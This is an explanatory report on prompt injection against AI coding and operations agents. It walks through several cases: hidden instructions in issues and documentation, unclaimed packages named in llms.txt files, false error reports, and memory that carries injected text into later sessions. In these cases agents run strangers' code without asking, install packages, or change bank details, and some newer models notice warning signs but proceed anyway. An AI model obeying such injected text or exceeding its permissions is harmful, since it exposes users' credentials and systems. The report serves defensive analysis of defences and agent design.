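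At Google, the researchers got around Gemini CLI's command restrictions and the isolation of its environment. They could steal credentials, and the attack could have compromised published software. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the top of the standard severity scale, and changed what the tool trusts when it runs unattended, even though this would break some existing set-ups. Google had already repaired Gemini CLI's repository after Aikido's report. The weak point in Codex was a file of standing instructions that the agent could write to, so an attacker's influence could persist. It is not very surprising that a startup misjudged how to deploy these agents on its own code, since the companies that build them did too.

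### Two proprietary agents under test

Most of the published flaws concern open-source tools or products that any customer can probe from outside. Agents built under a large company's coding standards and formal security reviews might be expected to do better. Eykholt and colleagues, whose team carries out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), tested two such products in 2025. Both are proprietary, and the researchers do not name them.

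One was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs. When the owner of a GitHub project added a special tag to an issue, the assistant copied the project's code, looked for the cause and proposed a fix. It could read files and run commands from an approved list. Its developers had left out commands they thought dangerous and banned the riskier options of some commands they allowed.

The researchers acted as a user who could only read the project and open issues. They used formatting to hide instructions in an issue, so that the assistant read text that the owner could not see on the page. The owner, unaware of the instructions, would add the tag. Several approved commands had lesser-known features that start other programs, and the researchers used these features to run their own code on the machine hosting the assistant.

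The researchers could connect from the machine to a server outside the company and could also access cloud storage that held copies of other customers' projects. The company's monitoring did not raise an alarm because it was designed to detect suspicious activity from outside, and all of this activity came from a trusted internal service.

The team worked on an isolated copy of the system and had the application's code to study, which a real attacker would lack. They argue that this only saved time, because the assistant posted detailed replies even when an injection failed, and anyone could install it on their own project and practise there first.

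The other product let customers build and publish their own agents, which could run Python programs. The attacker in this test was a paying user, so the test did not measure how easily an outsider could inject instructions, but it does show what an attacker could have reached through an injection. When the researchers asked for a program that would open a connection to an outside server, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it. The researchers could also run code from a debugging page without using the model. The environment did not limit outgoing connections, and it contained security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files left by one session were still there in later ones, where another customer might have found them.

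The researchers reported all their findings to the responsible teams, with technical details for the repairs, and asked what each had been relying on for protection. The GitHub assistant's developers answered that an owner who tags an issue consents to any action the agent then takes. They had also relied on the list of approved commands, and had assumed that cloud infrastructure that was safe for ordinary applications would be safe for agents too. Unlike an ordinary application, which does what its programmers wrote, the assistant ran commands that it composed after reading a stranger's text.

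Two products are a small sample, and neither represents proprietary software in general. But they are evidence against the idea that formal review alone catches the problem.

### Agents that read other people's software

In all the pipeline cases, the injected text arrived through a channel that a careful engineer might have flagged as open to the public. Developers also point agents at material they have chosen themselves, such as a library they are considering, and may not consider that a stranger wrote what the agent is reading.

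In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, altered a copy of an open-source library for looking up map locations. It added a disguised program and documentation that made running the program seem a normal part of checking the project. It then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents had their standard configuration, in a mode where an automatic check decides which commands are safe enough to run without asking the user. Each agent ran the program on its host machine without asking the user.

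The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs the newer Claude models noticed signs of a problem, such as added files that did not belong to the original library, but ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained any prompt injection, neither found it.

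This is hard to reconcile with the July 2026 test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models with an automatic check. AI Now's attack may have worked partly because its documentation contained no overt order. The documentation recommended a step that suited the user's task, so there was no conflict between the user's instructions and a stranger's for the model to detect. The results are also not directly comparable, because AI Now refined a single attack until it worked and reports that it succeeded "numerous times" without giving a rate. AI Now stopped once its code was running and did not try to break out of a sandbox.

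Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI counts this kind of attack as a vulnerability under its disclosure policy. AI Now still informed both companies and offered to help them reproduce it. The scenario is realistic enough, since intruders do tamper with popular open-source software. They compromised the machine-learning library Lightning in April 2026 and thousands of GitHub repositories in May.

Documentation can also expose an agent to attack even when nobody has tampered with it. Many companies now publish a file, usually called llms.txt, with instructions for agents on installing and using their products. Researchers at an Israeli startup, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies as Pandex, collected these files from 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms.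 Of these sites, 120 had a file that pointed to an unregistered software package or web address, according to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists likely causes including typing errors, abandoned or renamed packages, and documentation made up by a language model.

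The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and uploaded harmless packages that would report back when run. Tom's Hardware says the first report came after four minutes. Within an hour one had come from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed from other large companies and from startups. The packages also recorded which program had started the installation, and these records showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, were involved. None of the three companies that make them responded to requests for comment.

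This case falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection because the instruction came from a legitimate company and was honest when written. The attacker supplies only the package that the instruction says to install, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would find none. Human programmers also follow outdated installation instructions, but they may hesitate over a package that appeared yesterday. An agent with permission to run commands can install it before anyone has looked at it.

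A test from June 2026 reached more companies, and by a route closer to the operations assistant's. The security firm Tenet exploited Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Each customer's programs send their errors to an address, and Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose addresses were exposed, which allowed outsiders to submit false reports. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes how coding agents at more than 100 companies read such a report, then downloaded and ran Tenet's test package with the permissions of the developer using the agent. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex were all susceptible in Tenet's tests, on developers' own computers and in automated cloud pipelines.

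The Pandex and Tenet tests are the strongest evidence that the exposure extends beyond laboratories, because the code ran on the machines of companies doing normal work. Neither test shows how often agents run such code, since nobody knows how many read the faulty documentation or the false error reports without acting on them.

### Attacks by real intruders

There are far fewer public reports of hostile use of these methods than of demonstrations. The Cline release is the best-documented intrusion in which the attacker probably got in through an agent. Pandex also found one case in which, according to Tom's Hardware, someone had already used an unclaimed name from a documentation file to distribute real malware.

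Some people have injected instructions into strangers' agents without breaking into anything. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, turned out to have hidden an instruction in it that told coding agents to delete the user's jqwik tests and code. AI Now reports that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while other agents did not. The maintainer was fed up with people who let AI write their software and meant the instruction as a protest, but anyone whose agent obeyed it could lose work.

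In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts designed to extract data from the user's computer and the agent's operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company had used these prompts to combat abuse of its services. This was a real injection by a company that agents had reason to contact, though it was aimed at obtaining information rather than running code.

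Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This does not show that any intrusion has succeeded, but it suggests that criminals expect to profit from the method.

The record may be thin partly because intruders have had easier options. Shortly before Aikido published its findings, attackers in the Shai-Hulud 2.0 campaign had stolen credentials from software projects through an ordinary flaw in the projects' GitHub pipelines, with no language model involved. Another reason is that these attacks are hard to detect. In the IBM tests, a hijacked agent's commands looked like the activity of a trusted service to the monitoring system. The team also found that companies did not always log what an agent had read or why it acted, so a company that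 discovers stolen credentials may never learn that an agent leaked them.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The Cline attack became public because the intruder published a release that anyone could inspect. If the intruder had taken the token and never used it, the only visible sign would have been a few failed jobs in early February, which someone outside Cline noticed.

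## The case for making the model resist injected instructions

Khan's attack on his copy of Cline's repository worked because Claude followed the instructions in the issue. If Claude had treated the issue only as a bug report, the attacker could not have used Claude to reach the shared cache or the publishing credentials. One view is that engineers should solve the problem inside the model.

An agent that reliably ignored instructions injected into the content it reads could keep all its tools. The dental software company could let its assistant read tickets, search the web and edit configuration files in one session, and nobody would have to work out which settings control what a server launches. Cline's engineers tried to restrict their agent but overlooked the cache, and a resistant model would have protected them despite that mistake. This protection also spreads quickly, because every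 company that switches to a more resistant model gets it, including those with no security staff.

Even people who prefer to restrict agents leave open the possibility that models could reliably resist injected instructions. Meta intends its Agents Rule of Two to apply only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", as quoted in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025).

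### Training a model to rank its sources

Role tags do little by themselves, so developers train models to respect the ranking that the tags express. A developer starts with an ordinary task, such as summarising a customer's email, and inserts into the email an instruction to do something else. The correct answer is the summary the model would have written without the insertion. Training makes this answer more likely and one that follows the inserted instruction less likely. After many examples with different tasks and wordings, the model should also resist instructions it has never seen.

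*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) lists Instruction Hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign as methods of this type. All three rely on the model to apply the ranking, and none independently limits the tool calls the model then makes.

A model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent needs to follow some instructions in outside content. For example, when an operations assistant looks up the company's restart procedure through a tool, it gets a list of instructions to follow. The model therefore has to learn which sources have authority over which decisions, because it can't tell this from a passage's wording alone.

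Attackers will also try wordings that the developer never thought of. In adversarial training, the developer uses an automated attacker to keep producing new examples. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an attacker model called GPT-Red through self-play and rewarded it for the attacks it found. The attacker plants instructions in material such as web pages and files, and the model in training tries to do its task anyway. Its failures show where it needs more practice, and as it improves, the attacker has to find new attacks.

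OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and safety tests published with the model, says this training aims to strengthen resistance without reducing the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. Keeping that ability matters because a model that refused to act on anything it read would be safe but useless. Models are already too suspicious in some cases. Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports OpenAI's observation that its models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection.

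### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Developers can have one read each web page, ticket or tool result before the agent does, and remove suspicious passages or stop the session. They can also have one compare each proposed tool call with what the user asked for. Some products use this second kind of check instead of asking a person for approval.

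The developer has to decide how suspicious a passage must look before the classifier acts. Suppose one passage in 10,000 is hostile, and the classifier catches 99 percent of hostile passages but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will raise about a hundred false alarms for every attack it catches. A more lenient setting would interrupt less work but let more attacks through.

Safeguards of this sort can still make a large difference to a weak model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives results for agents that use a web browser. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 80 percent of the time without safeguards and 7 percent with them. Attacks on the later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 1 of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them, so most of the improvement between the two models came from the model itself.

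### Results for recent models

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in September 2026. In the company's own test of indirect injection, 0.21 percent of attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77 percent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test used GPT-Red, and OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model had been trained against similar attacks. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but the card describes no such precaution for injections.

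Gray Swan, an outside security company that holds contests in hijacking agents, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from contests in early 2026, which covered coding, computer use and other tools. The attackers' goals included stealing data, destroying it and compromising systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results on Gray Swan's benchmark for 15 attempts, where an attack succeeds if any attempt works. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's figures.

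| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The two companies may have selected different attacks and used different safeguards, so the table is better evidence of each company's progress than of which company is ahead. Anthropic described the Mythos 5 result as the best yet on this benchmark when it released the model, and Opus 5 has since beaten it.

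Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, reports a coding test in which an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41 percent, down from 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8. For browser agents, The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

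The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security vendor PromptArmor. It consists of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says that it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in finding weaknesses, but if it is right, the model resisted the attacks in other benchmarks and failed when the tasks were longer and more realistic.

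The gains also vary among models from the same developer. Bao gives scores on OpenAI's indirect-injection tests of 97.13 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80 percent for GPT-6 Luna, which serves ChatGPT's free users. Luna failed about twenty times as often as Astra. It may also have become less resistant since the previous version. TechRepublic reports a failure rate of 2.94 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 4.20 percent for GPT-6 Luna, although the tests may have changed in between. A company that processes thousands of tickets has good reason to choose a cheap model, but it then won't get the best model's resistance.

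Results also depend heavily on the setting. OpenAI built a test in which an agent doing a browsing task comes across a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none. Sol's failure rate was 3.77 percent with GPT-Red's attacks and 27 percent within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, so an engineer who had seen only the lowest figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

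### Attacks that contain no order

In most benchmarks, the attacker plants an instruction telling the agent to do something unrelated to its task. Zhang and colleagues, at Amazon, built a benchmark of 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with the task already under way. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over damaged goods, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence falsely supports a refund of $1,074.99. An agent that believes the buyer still completes its task but refunds the wrong amount.

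In 31 of the cases, the agent maintains an open-source repository and the attacker is an outside contributor, much as at Cline. Each attack targets part of the agent's decision, such as its goal, the rules it should apply or its beliefs about the situation. The researchers ran the cases on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4 percent. Attacks that misstated the current situation still succeeded 12.1 percent of the time, because they looked less like instructions. Another defence checked each tool call against a policy for the task, but it hardly helped because the agent was calling the right tool with a wrong value. Attacks succeeded 15.4 percent of the time with this defence, compared with 17.0 percent with no defence.

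The gap comes from what the detectors look for, which a better model doesn't change, though newer models would probably do better overall. AI Now's doctored documentation worked in much the same way. On a company's servers, a false statement about which software source the company has approved could have the same effect.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. As Willison recounts, they tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers that could try repeatedly and adjust to each defence had success rates above 90 percent against most of the 12. The researchers also ran an online contest with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, and the contestants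 defeated every defence.

The paper mainly criticised testing a defence with a fixed list of attacks. Such a test measures how well the defence works against attackers who have never seen it. A real attacker can study the defence first, so Willison, in his summary, called fixed lists "an almost useless way" to evaluate one. The authors hoped that reliable defences would follow, but Willison doubted it and concluded that developers should restrict their agents in the meantime.

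The results apply to defences published by 2025, so they don't show that Astra or Opus 5 would be as easy to attack. Developers have also begun to test in more similar ways. Anthropic tests its browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that this kind of attacker succeeds 1 percent of the time, which it calls a meaningful risk. It also reports that Anthropic employs human experts to attack its models and enters outside contests.

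Tests have also become harder. In February 2026, all 200 attempted coding attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to VentureBeat. By June, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded 2.09 percent of the time in Anthropic's coding test. The increase is more likely due to a stronger attacker than a weaker model.

These tests are still easier for a defence than the 2025 contest was, because attacks that combine known techniques are easier to withstand than new ones invented by 500 people for money. Human contestants did write Gray Swan's attacks, but the contests took place months before Astra's release, so the contestants probably weren't aiming at Astra. Astra's 8.5 percent is therefore closer to the result of a test with a fixed list of attacks than to what a determined crowd would achieve against the finished product. It is uncertain how today's best models, with all their safeguards on,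 would fare against such a crowd.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate is less comforting when the attacker can keep trying. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

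With *p* at 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The odds are better than even after 69 attempts. Cutting *p* to 0.1 percent lowers the chance for 100 attempts to about 10 percent, but 1,000 attempts raise it to about 63 percent again. A program could send the dental company that many tickets unless the company limits how many it accepts.

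In the formula, *p* is the rate for a single attempt, but published figures often cover several attempts. For example, Gray Swan's 8.5 percent for Astra includes 15 attempts at each scenario, so using it as *p* would greatly overstate the danger.

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists a message once will often resist it again, and some set-ups may be almost impossible to hijack while others are easy. Suppose the 1 percent success rate is an average over 100 companies, one always vulnerable and the other 99 never. An attacker who picks one company at random and tries 100 times still has only a 1 percent chance of success.

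Something like this happened in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. The measured chance of a breach after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 79 percent by the eighth attempt, and a breach would have been practically certain long before the 200th.

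The formula can also give too low a figure, because attackers learn. Each reply from the agent may reveal which safeguard stopped the attempt or which tools are available, and the attacker can use that in the next attempt. *p* then rises as the attacker continues. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports the extreme example, in which attackers who could adjust broke defences that had looked almost perfect. Attackers also learn from each other, so the first attempt on one company may draw on many earlier attempts on others.

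A single successful injection can do more harm when the agent can write to servers. An attacker who gets through once in 100 tries spoils only one morning's summary if the dental company's assistant just summarises tickets. If the assistant can reconfigure servers, that one success may leave the attacker's program running there, and resisting the next 10,000 injections would not remove it.

### What a lower success rate still achieves

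People who favour training the model can fairly reply to this arithmetic that each attempt takes attackers some effort. At a success rate of 17.8 percent per attempt, an attacker needs between five and six attempts on average. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports a single-attempt rate of 0.43 percent for Mythos Preview in the same kind of test, which raises the average to more than 230. Each failure also gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

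The effect can be large. Let *d* be the chance that the company notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out. If *p* and *d* stay constant, the attacker gets in first with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

Suppose the company notices only one failed attack in twenty. The attacker then gets in unnoticed about 81 percent of the time at Opus 4.6's attack success rate, and about 8 percent of the time at Mythos Preview's. The monitoring is equally poor in both cases, but attacks on Mythos Preview usually fail many more times before one succeeds, which gives the company far more chances to notice.

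The calculation assumes that the attacker practises on the victim, but careful attackers can practise on a copy, as Khan and the IBM team both did. They can make hundreds of attempts that the victim never sees, then submit the one that worked. Giving every customer the same good model also has a drawback, because an injection that works on one customer's agent may work on many others. AI Now's attack even worked on other models.

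A resistant model is also useful as one layer of defense among several. If a classifier misses one injection in ten and the model obeys one in a hundred, only one in a thousand gets through, provided that their failures are independent. They often fail on the same attacks, however. An injection that reads like ordinary evidence may get past both, because both judge it from the text. Safeguards stopped more than 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a browser, but VentureBeat reports that on the graphical interface they reduced the breach rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

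Limits on what the agent's account can do don't depend on the model's judgement, so a resistant model combines better with them than with another model reading the same text. Resistance also helps designs that assume the model will be fooled, because they have fewer hijacked sessions to contain.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. With Astra, its most resistant model at the time, OpenAI added monitoring to all external use with tools. This monitoring requires significant computing power and checks for misbehaviour by the model, whatever the cause. OpenAI describes it as an additional layer of protection.

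## The case for withholding one capability from each session

If the session that reads tickets has no power over the servers, the dental software company can tolerate a model that is sometimes fooled. Meta built its Agents Rule of Two, published on 31 October 2025, on that idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, a session that runs without supervision may have at most two of three properties:

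- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

A task that needs all three in one session requires supervision, by which Meta means a person's approval or some other reliable check. The limit applies to each session, so an agent could have A and B in the morning and B and C in the afternoon if it starts the afternoon with an empty context.

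Meta's first example is an invented assistant called Email-Bot, which reads its user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developers can prevent this by letting Email-Bot read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), by running it somewhere with no real inbox (removing B), or by letting it write to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft (removing C). In the second and third designs, the model may still follow the instructions in the spam, but the attacker doesn't get the inbox. Repeating the attack doesn't help, because the capability is still missing.

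### The browser rule behind it

Meta credits two sources, Willison's lethal trifecta and a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the browser rule to 2019. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code may have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a mistake in the code that opens images can let a malformed image corrupt the program's memory, which an attacker may be able to use to take over the program. Chrome's security team will generally reject a feature that has all three properties. The developer can then rewrite the code in a safer language, run it in a sandbox, or accept input only from a source whose identity the browser can prove.

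Agent developers have no equivalent yet of switching to a safer language. If David C is right that language models are inherently confusable, every agent already contains the unsafe component, and applying Chromium's rule strictly would force developers to choose between untrusted input and high privilege. Meta's version looks more permissive because it splits privilege into B and C and allows untrusted input with either one.

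### The dispute over untrusted input and write access

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to that label for one pair, since an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change state (C) may do harm without seeing anything private. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. A session without B may freely write to and communicate with systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security, such as a tight sandbox cut off from production (the servers customers use). Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

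The diagram lists production settings and source code under B, so a session with permission to reconfigure a production server has both B and C and must do without A. An unsupervised operations agent may therefore read strangers' text or write to production servers, but not both. The rule thus covers the assistant that could edit a configuration file without seeing any private data, which the lethal trifecta did not.

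Engineers still have to work out which systems are sensitive and what each session can reach. The listed permissions for Cline's issue-sorting job gave it little beyond A and C, so an engineer applying the rule could easily have approved it. But the job also had B, because the shared cache gave it a path to the publishing credentials.

### Filtering text by its author

Meta's example of an agent with server access is the "High-Velocity Internal Coder", which writes and runs code across an organisation's infrastructure. It needs to access some production systems (B) and change them (C), with as few human interruptions as possible, so it has to give up processing untrusted input (A). Meta proposes to filter everything that enters the model's context by "author-lineage", meaning who wrote it. If the filter removes something harmless, a person can review the item and let the agent see it.

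Meta doesn't describe how such a filter would work, but GitHub has built one for agents that work on code repositories. According to GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the filter gives each item a trust level based on the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has endorsed the item. The developer chooses a minimum level, and the filter removes everything below it before the model sees the results.

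| Minimum level | What the agent may see | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main code | Reviewing and restructuring code |
| Approved | The above, plus text by the project's owners, members and collaborators | Updating documentation |
| Unapproved | The above, plus text by other contributors, including first-time ones | Sorting public issues |
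| None | Everything except text by blocked users | Detecting spam |

According to GitHub's documentation, the default for public repositories is "approved". At Cline, that setting would have kept strangers' issues from reaching Claude, but it would also have left Claude with little to do, because Cline had set it up to answer those issues. The "unapproved" level would let more of them through, but a patient attacker can get past it by becoming a contributor.

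In private repositories, GitHub applies no filter by default and counts every item as approved. That is reasonable if only employees can write there. But if the dental company's support form automatically turned each complaint into an issue in a private repository, GitHub would wrongly count the customer's words as trusted.

A maintainer can also raise the level of a single item by adding a label or, if the project allows it, a thumbs-up. But an issue can contain instructions that its reader can't see, as in the IBM team's test, and a maintainer who endorses it would let those through too. GitHub also acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will treat whatever the attacker posts as trusted.

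Chromium sets a much stricter standard for a trustworthy source, requiring cryptographic proof that the data comes from a company the browser can trust. The security blog mbgsec doubted that Meta's filter could work for code, because most commits (saved changes to a project) have no signature to prove who made them. GitHub avoids the problem by relying on its own record of accounts and accepted changes, which is easier to use but offers weaker proof.

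A trusted author can include text from an untrusted source, as when an engineer pastes a customer's error message into an internal note. GitHub's highest level has a similar gap, since it covers accepted changes by any author and relies on whoever accepted them having read them carefully.

### What a server agent can still do

If the dental company applies the rule to its operations assistant and withholds A, the assistant can still carry out an engineer's request, install a configuration that the engineers have reviewed, renew a security certificate or add servers when traffic rises. It can also respond to measurements such as disk use, because a number can't contain a stranger's instructions. But it can't read tickets, search the open web or look at raw logs, which contain text that visitors typed. It may therefore detect that a server is failing but be unable to read the error message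 that explains why.

This version can still break a server by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own errors or excessive privileges, and that it supplements the older principle of giving software only the access it needs. The restart loops that Podala Narasimha worries about could happen in a session that had read no external content.

Without B, the assistant works on a copy of the servers that contains invented appointments. It can read the ticket, search the web, reproduce the fault and try one repair after another, and it doesn't matter if it destroys the copy. It can still do most troubleshooting this way, but not for faults that appear only with real traffic or data. The copy must not hold production credentials or share storage with a production system, since Cline was compromised through shared storage. When the assistant finds a repair, a person or another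 program still has to apply it to the real servers.

Without C, the assistant can read tickets alongside production logs and settings and explain what has gone wrong, but an engineer makes the repair. The company also has to stop the assistant from sending data out, which rules out ordinary web browsing. As a compromise, the agent could open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, as in Meta's travel assistant example, and never one it composed itself. An injection then couldn't make it hide a password in an address. A hostile ticket could still produce a misleading diagnosis, and Meta says its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

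None of these versions can read a customer's complaint and repair the production server without an engineer's involvement, because that job needs all three properties. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

### Changing the combination during a session

A session can change which two properties it has. In Meta's example, an agent begins with A and C and uses the internet, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The agent can't switch back because whatever it read on the internet is still in its context. Meta leaves out the details of other safe switches, but says they must prevent an attack from getting from untrusted text to a sensitive system and then to an outside effect.

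Capability C covers both communicating and changing state, so turning off communication isn't enough when the internal system is a server. An agent that has read a forum page may inspect the production servers only if its tools for writing to them have been removed. It can research and diagnose a fault in that session, but it needs another session to make the repair.

The opposite order also passes Meta's test. A session could carry out planned maintenance with B and C, then lose its write tools before it opens the night's tickets. In both cases, code outside the model has to make the switch, because a hijacked model might ignore an instruction to give up its tools. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they involve, so software could allow a call, block it or ask for approval.

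### Text that waits for a later session

Starting a new session clears the model's context but not the disk. Suppose the dental company splits the assistant's work between two sessions. The night session reads tickets and production logs, cannot change the servers, and saves its findings in a notes file. The morning session reads no tickets, but it opens the notes to see what needs doing and then edits the servers' configuration. A sentence from a hostile ticket can still pass through the notes file to the morning session, which can act on it, even though the night session seems to have only A and B and the morning session only B and C.

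Whether this breaks Meta's rule depends on what counts as changing state, which is property C. mbgsec asked whether C includes an agent's internal state, guessed that it didn't, and called the question crucial for agents that keep a permanent scratch pad. If a notes file counts, the night session has all three properties and can't save its findings without supervision. That would close the gap, but agents that read outside text and private data would have to work without memory.

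In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often text from one session affects a later one. They built 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance for an agent with a memory, a file system and 14 tools. In each case, the agent first received the attacker's content. They then ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept what the agent had stored, and gave the agent a harmless request in a new session.

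On average across five models, the agent stored the attacker's content 77 percent of the time. A later session loaded the stored content in 86 percent of those cases, and the loaded content had the effect the attacker wanted 65 percent of the time. Overall, about 42 percent of attacks succeeded. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for attacks that tried to change the agent's actions. The models included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but none of the most resistant ones, so the rates would probably be lower with Astra or Opus 5.

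The victim may not notice anything wrong. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to name Harbor Clearing, a company, in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a standing rule. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary and gets one that lists Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel.

Files of standing instructions are especially exposed. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that agents treat these files as if the user had written them, although developers often copy them from strangers online. Some defences don't address the problem; *Bounded Agents* (2026), for instance, prevents dangerous pairs of actions within a session but assumes that the attacker can't operate across sessions.

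The same thing can happen between agents that work at the same time. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. Only one agent read email, and its only other ability was to pass text on. Each agent obeyed the Rule of Two on its own, but four broke it once they worked together, because text from emails reached them through messages or a shared ledger, and all four could see private data and change something.

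Alhindi then sent the team an email telling any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is old and easy to fool, so those rates are weak evidence about current models. But the team was vulnerable because of how its agents were connected, and reviewing one agent at a time would not have found the problem. Alhindi's check traces where text can travel across the whole team. It warns when outsiders' words and private data can both reach an agent that can change something. The dental company could apply the same check to its two sessions by treating the notes file as a connection between them.

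### Keeping an "untrusted" label on stored data

The usual proposal, which *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) sets out for an agent's memory, is to label whatever the agent saves. Once a session has read outside text, it counts as untrusted until it ends, and anything it saves gets a permanent untrusted label. A later session that loads the saved entry also becomes untrusted, and the software around the model then blocks any tool that would send data out. The attacker's text is therefore never in the same session as a working tool for sending data out, even if the text persuades the model.

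*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) does this for files and commands. It is a command line for agents that records which files each command opens and which sites it contacts. If any of these is untrusted, or the session already is, Flowsh labels every file the command writes as untrusted. The label stays on the file after the session ends and after the computer restarts. If an untrusted session tries to change certain files, such as start-up scripts, Flowsh holds the change back and asks the user.

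At the dental company, the night's notes would carry the label, and as soon as the morning session opened them, it could no longer edit the configuration on its own. The company would no longer have to predict which sessions will read untrusted text, because the restriction would depend on what each session had read.

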